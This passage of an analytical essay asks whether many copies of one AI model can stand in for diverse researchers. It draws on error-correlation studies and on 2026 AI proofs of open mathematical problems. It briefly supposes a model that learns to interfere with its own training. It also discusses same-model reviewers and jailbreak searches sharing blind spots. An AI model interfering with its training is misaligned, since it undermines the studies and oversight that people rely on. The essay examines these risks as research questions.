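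Measurement can also help in choosing a panel. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two strong but redundant members with lower-ranked models. The panels' effective size rose by 25 to 56%, and their accuracy rose slightly, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. Choosing by developer is less reliable. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), an auditor from a different model family shared just as many errors with the judge as one from the same family. Pairing a model that tends to avoid a firm verdict with a more decisive one was more useful.

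On a fuzzy task, nobody has the answers needed to count the errors, so one option is to estimate their correlation from other data. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) used 38 models' repeated answers to 100 open-ended prompts to predict which models would give the same wrong answers on unrelated tests. A laboratory might do the same for copies with different prompts. But Bowkis and colleagues warn that the pattern of shared errors can change suddenly. For example, if a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every study that had assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at once.

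No published study appears to test their claim directly, by comparing how often copies make the same mistakes as each other in alignment research with how often people do. Such a test seems feasible. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research problems that people solved after a model's training data ends, so that the experimenters know the answers and the model doesn't. Experimenters could also plant flaws in alignment studies and ask copies and human researchers to find them.

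Suppose each copy and each person misses 20% of the flaws. Two reviewers with unrelated errors would both miss a given flaw 4% of the time. If two copies both missed it 15% of the time and two people 6%, the error correlations would be 0.69 and 0.13. A large panel of copies would then be equivalent to about 1.5 independent reviewers, and a large human panel to about eight. But the experimenters could plant only flaws they already knew about, so the test would not count the mistakes that people and copies both miss.

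## Open mathematical problems solved by AI in 2026

During 2026, a handful of AI models solved famous mathematical problems that large and varied communities of mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. These results are the strongest case against the worry that shared mistakes would hold back copies of one model. Shared mistakes do the most harm where nobody can tell a right answer from a wrong one, and in mathematics a computer can often check the answer.

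djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 fell within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four.

djbinder found no support for the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples (single cases that refute a general claim), which a long search can turn up without much insight. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

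So copies of a model can clearly do more than repeat what a human field has already tried, but this doesn't show that they search as widely as a field does. A list of open problems contains only those that people got stuck on, so a capable newcomer with different habits should do well on it, as Hong and Page's model predicts. A fair comparison would also have people attempt problems that the AI models had failed to solve.

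### How many copies the results needed

On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. The company attributes almost all of the results to a single agent with a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the average at about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing per result, which is too little for a swarm of thousands. The release is therefore strong evidence of one agent's ability but weak evidence of what thousands of copies can do together.

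Two earlier results did come from groups of agents. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes how the agents produced both. The table compares them with the October release.

| Result | Agents | Text written | Human direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros of the zeta function (Anthropic, August) | About 60 | 31 million tokens | One request from a non-mathematician |
| Navier–Stokes equations (OpenAI, September) | About 10,000 | 130 billion tokens | Disputed |
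| 372 open problems (OpenAI, October) | Almost always one | Very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens each | A single prompt |

The August result began when an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, open since 1859, is that all the important points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line. Claude generated more than 600 initial ideas and directed about 60 other agents. It proved that more than 66% of those points lie on the line, up from a previous best of about 42%, but did not prove the hypothesis. Anthropic described the improvement as an unintended by-product of the request. Mathematicians then condensed the argument, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, confirmed the result.

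In September, OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. The agents averaged about 13 million tokens each, which is within the range for one October result. The source of the research direction is disputed. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent about a year on the same line of work, using AI agents from both companies, and had just solved two related problems. Buckmaster says OpenAI's run began after word of their progress reached the company. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts to its coding agent. If the direction did come from people, the result shows how well copies of one model can pursue a promising approach, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they would have found that approach themselves.

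Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November using the company's internal Claude models. Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing the proof took, according to Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026). An expert's involvement also makes the proof a poorer test of what copies of a model can do by themselves.

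The October release included a way to multiply two n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, down from a previous best of about n^2.371. On 24 November OpenAI proved, in a paper that names no human authors, that no method can beat an exponent of 2.25. The computer scientist William Gasarch had thought that 2.25 might be the best possible, but wrote in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that the idea of anyone proving it had never come up. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proof on 25 November but did not give the number of agents or their prompts, so it is hard to say how much using copies of one model contributed to the result.

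OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems and made progress on roughly 9% of them. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000. If each failure cost as much as a success, attempting all the problems cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $10,800 per result. The success rate doesn't show whether more copies of the model would have solved many of the other 3,600 problems or whether the model lacked the right approach to them. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't check how much help most of the prompts contained.

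### Two proofs of one theorem

On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a theorem about two similar formulas, the determinant and the permanent of a square matrix. Both formulas take every possible way of choosing one entry from each row and column, and multiply the chosen entries together. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant adds half and subtracts the rest. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly, but the theorem shows that no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of n, the size of the matrix.

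Two companies' models proved the same theorem, so their proofs give some indication of how similar different models are. In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains that Anthropic's proof uses a variant of a known tool, Strassen's asymptotic spectrum, to split the problem into two cases. One case needs an argument about the rank of matrices, and the other needs diagonalization, an old technique that constructs something different from every item on a list.

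Opinions differ on how closely OpenAI's proof resembles this one. Aaronson's first impression, in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), was that the two proofs use similar techniques, some form of compression and then diagonalization. The science journalist 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps. A Chinese news article, 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), describes the routes as different.

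The two proofs also give different bounds, so their arguments must differ somewhere. Constants aside, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps must be at least n raised to the power L^(1/3), where L = log₂ n. In OpenAI's bound, the power is L^(1/4). Both powers grow without limit, so no fixed power of n is enough. When L is 1,000, the first power is 10 and the second is about 5.6.

The two models probably followed the same broad plan but carried it out differently. This is only weak evidence that they approach problems in similar ways, because there may be few ways to prove this theorem, and two human teams that had read the same literature might also have chosen the same plan. It is more striking that both proofs took a more direct route than geometric complexity theory, a programme that human researchers had designed with this question as its first target, and that neither proof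 used it.

Anthropic says that an internal research version of Claude discovered the proof of VP ≠ VNP, wrote the 70-page paper and translated the argument into Lean, and that the company's researchers helped with the presentation (Faisal, 2026, *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*). Neither Fortnow nor Aaronson reports how many copies worked on either proof.

### New concepts or new combinations

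If AI models only recombine what people already know, copies of one model could run out of ideas once the useful combinations are gone. Several of the 2026 results look like recombination. Fortnow describes the VP ≠ VNP proof largely in terms of known tools, and Anthropic presented the August result on the zeta function as an extension of mathematicians' existing ideas.

The mathematician Roman Sauer gave a more detailed example in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, a different branch of mathematics. The trick and two papers based on it appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, in Sauer's words, "could not be farther apart". He still called the solutions "deeply creative".

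This suggests that a seemingly narrow habit of the models in Chen, Zhao and Cohan's study, which kept proposing to connect separate lines of work, may be useful in mathematics. No person could read the whole mathematical literature, so the field may have lacked a researcher who keeps trying to connect distant parts of it. The habit does rely on human variety, since people had to develop the separate parts first.

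Other researchers credit the models with more than recombination. 张 reports that Tom Gur, a computer scientist at Cambridge, thinks the work on VP ≠ VNP goes far beyond earlier techniques. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, who in November solved a decades-old problem about networks, wrote that AI had generated their paper's main ideas. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians could use the "clever new ideas" in the October papers to do new things. These views are compatible with Fortnow's description, because a new combination of old tools can achieve something that none of them could alone.

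Nobody can yet make this judgement about the Riemann hypothesis. Its proof exists only as Lean code, which a computer has verified but no person understands. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 036* that mathematicians have proposed a joint project to turn the code into a proof people can read and to study any new mathematics it contains.

The sharpest disagreement concerns P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Fortnow argues in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that there are no good approaches to it, and that using language models on it is like "getting many cavemen working together to get to the moon". This is the clearest form of the worry about using copies of one model, because adding more searchers achieves nothing if none of them has the necessary concepts.

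A reader named Patrick replied that AI may soon do hundreds of years' worth of mathematical research in months or even days. Few people would confidently rule out human mathematicians settling P versus NP in hundreds of years. Patrick cited the example of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, which people eventually proved with techniques that didn't exist when Kepler posed it.

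The reply is good, and it also shows what the cavemen comparison leaves out. People did get to the moon, after many generations had built on one another's work. The results so far don't settle whether copies of one model can build up concepts in the same way, with each round of work producing tools that the original model lacked, since most came from single short runs.

Forecasts in either direction deserve little weight. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) now feels that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off, but he had never expected the lower bound for matrix multiplication to be much easier. Fortnow admits in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that in 2022 he failed to imagine that AI would be finding proofs within five years.

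### Swarms without supplied ideas

In most of these cases, somebody gave the model a precise question. Gusev and Bernal Neira of Purdue University tested what agents do with much less guidance. They gave swarms of ordinary coding agents a short description of a topic or a whole field, along with access to papers and computing tools, but supplied no scientific ideas. The agents had a standing instruction to make real, correct and useful progress and not to stop.

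Within weeks, the agents had produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas: optimization, thermodynamics, transport, aggregation kinetics (how particles clump together) and catalysis. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, and Lean-style proof software had verified several of the results. Some of the work came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been on public sale for almost two months.

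This shows that agents can find worthwhile questions without a person choosing them. It is weaker evidence of breadth, because a few techniques applied repeatedly can produce many results. The researchers describe much of the output as incremental, like most of a scientist's work, and they don't yet know how much of it is new.

The agents produced results faster than the two researchers could review them, and a full review would take months. A fresh agent had reviewed every result, but if it ran on the same model as the agent that produced the result, it may have shared that agent's blind spots. Checking AI output is a milder problem for other scientists. In a survey that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, 46% of the scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

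### Checking in place of diversity

Mathematics suits copies of one model because a proof checker removes the need for independent reviewers. Suppose copies make 10,000 attempts at a problem and ten are sound. The table shows how many attempts pass a checker that accepts every sound one and some unsound ones.

| Chance of accepting an unsound attempt | Sound attempts accepted | Unsound attempts accepted |
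|---|---|---|
| 0 (a proof checker) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10 |
| 5% | 10 | 500 |

A proof checker rejects all 9,990 failures, so they waste only computing time. One success is enough, and the formula for repeated attempts applies in full. If the attempts are instead judged by a reviewer who misses 5% of the unsound ones, only about one accepted result in 50 is sound. Running more copies doesn't improve that share, because it increases the sound and unsound results in the same proportion.

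If a second reviewer also missed 5% of unsound attempts, but its mistakes were unrelated to the first reviewer's, the 500 unsound attempts that the first had missed would fall to 25. If the second reviewer were a copy of the first and missed three-quarters of what the first had missed, 375 would remain. Where there is no proof checker, independent reviewers are therefore needed to catch unsound attempts.

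A checker helps less with breadth, because it can't show which approach is missing. But it reduces the effort of trying unpromising ideas, so an operator can let copies try hundreds of them. It also accepts a strange argument as readily as a familiar one, whereas the scientists in Bao and colleagues' study preferred to pursue ideas like their own.

### Which alignment problems resemble mathematics

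Some alignment research consists of proofs, for example that a training method has a certain property. Copies of one model should do this as well as they do other mathematics, but a proof checker verifies only the statement it receives. Torres points out that the Lean statement of the matrix multiplication result covers only calculations without division, while the theorem in the paper allows division. Mathematicians can notice such a gap because they agree on what the theorem should state. Researchers have no comparable agreement on how to state formally that a model is safe.

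Copies of one model are also well suited to searching for flaws. An agent that finds a prompt that defeats a model's safety training can demonstrate it immediately, little is lost when an attempt fails, and one success is enough. But if the search finds nothing, the conclusion that the model has no serious flaws depends on how widely the copies searched, and ten thousand of them may all have overlooked the same kind of attack.

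Work on benchmarks falls in between. In Anthropic's August experiment, failed attempts wasted little, but the automatic score was an imperfect check. A method could score well on one jailbreak benchmark and hardly help on others. Such a score is like an unsound proof that passes checking.

Deciding whether a new model is safe to release has none of the three features. No program can check the decision, one favourable study doesn't settle it, and a wrong answer could be disastrous. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared errors to do the most damage on fuzzy tasks like this one.

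*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work on "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. If he is right, copies of one model will speed up AI capabilities research, which has many tests, sooner than they speed up the judgements about safety that no test can settle.
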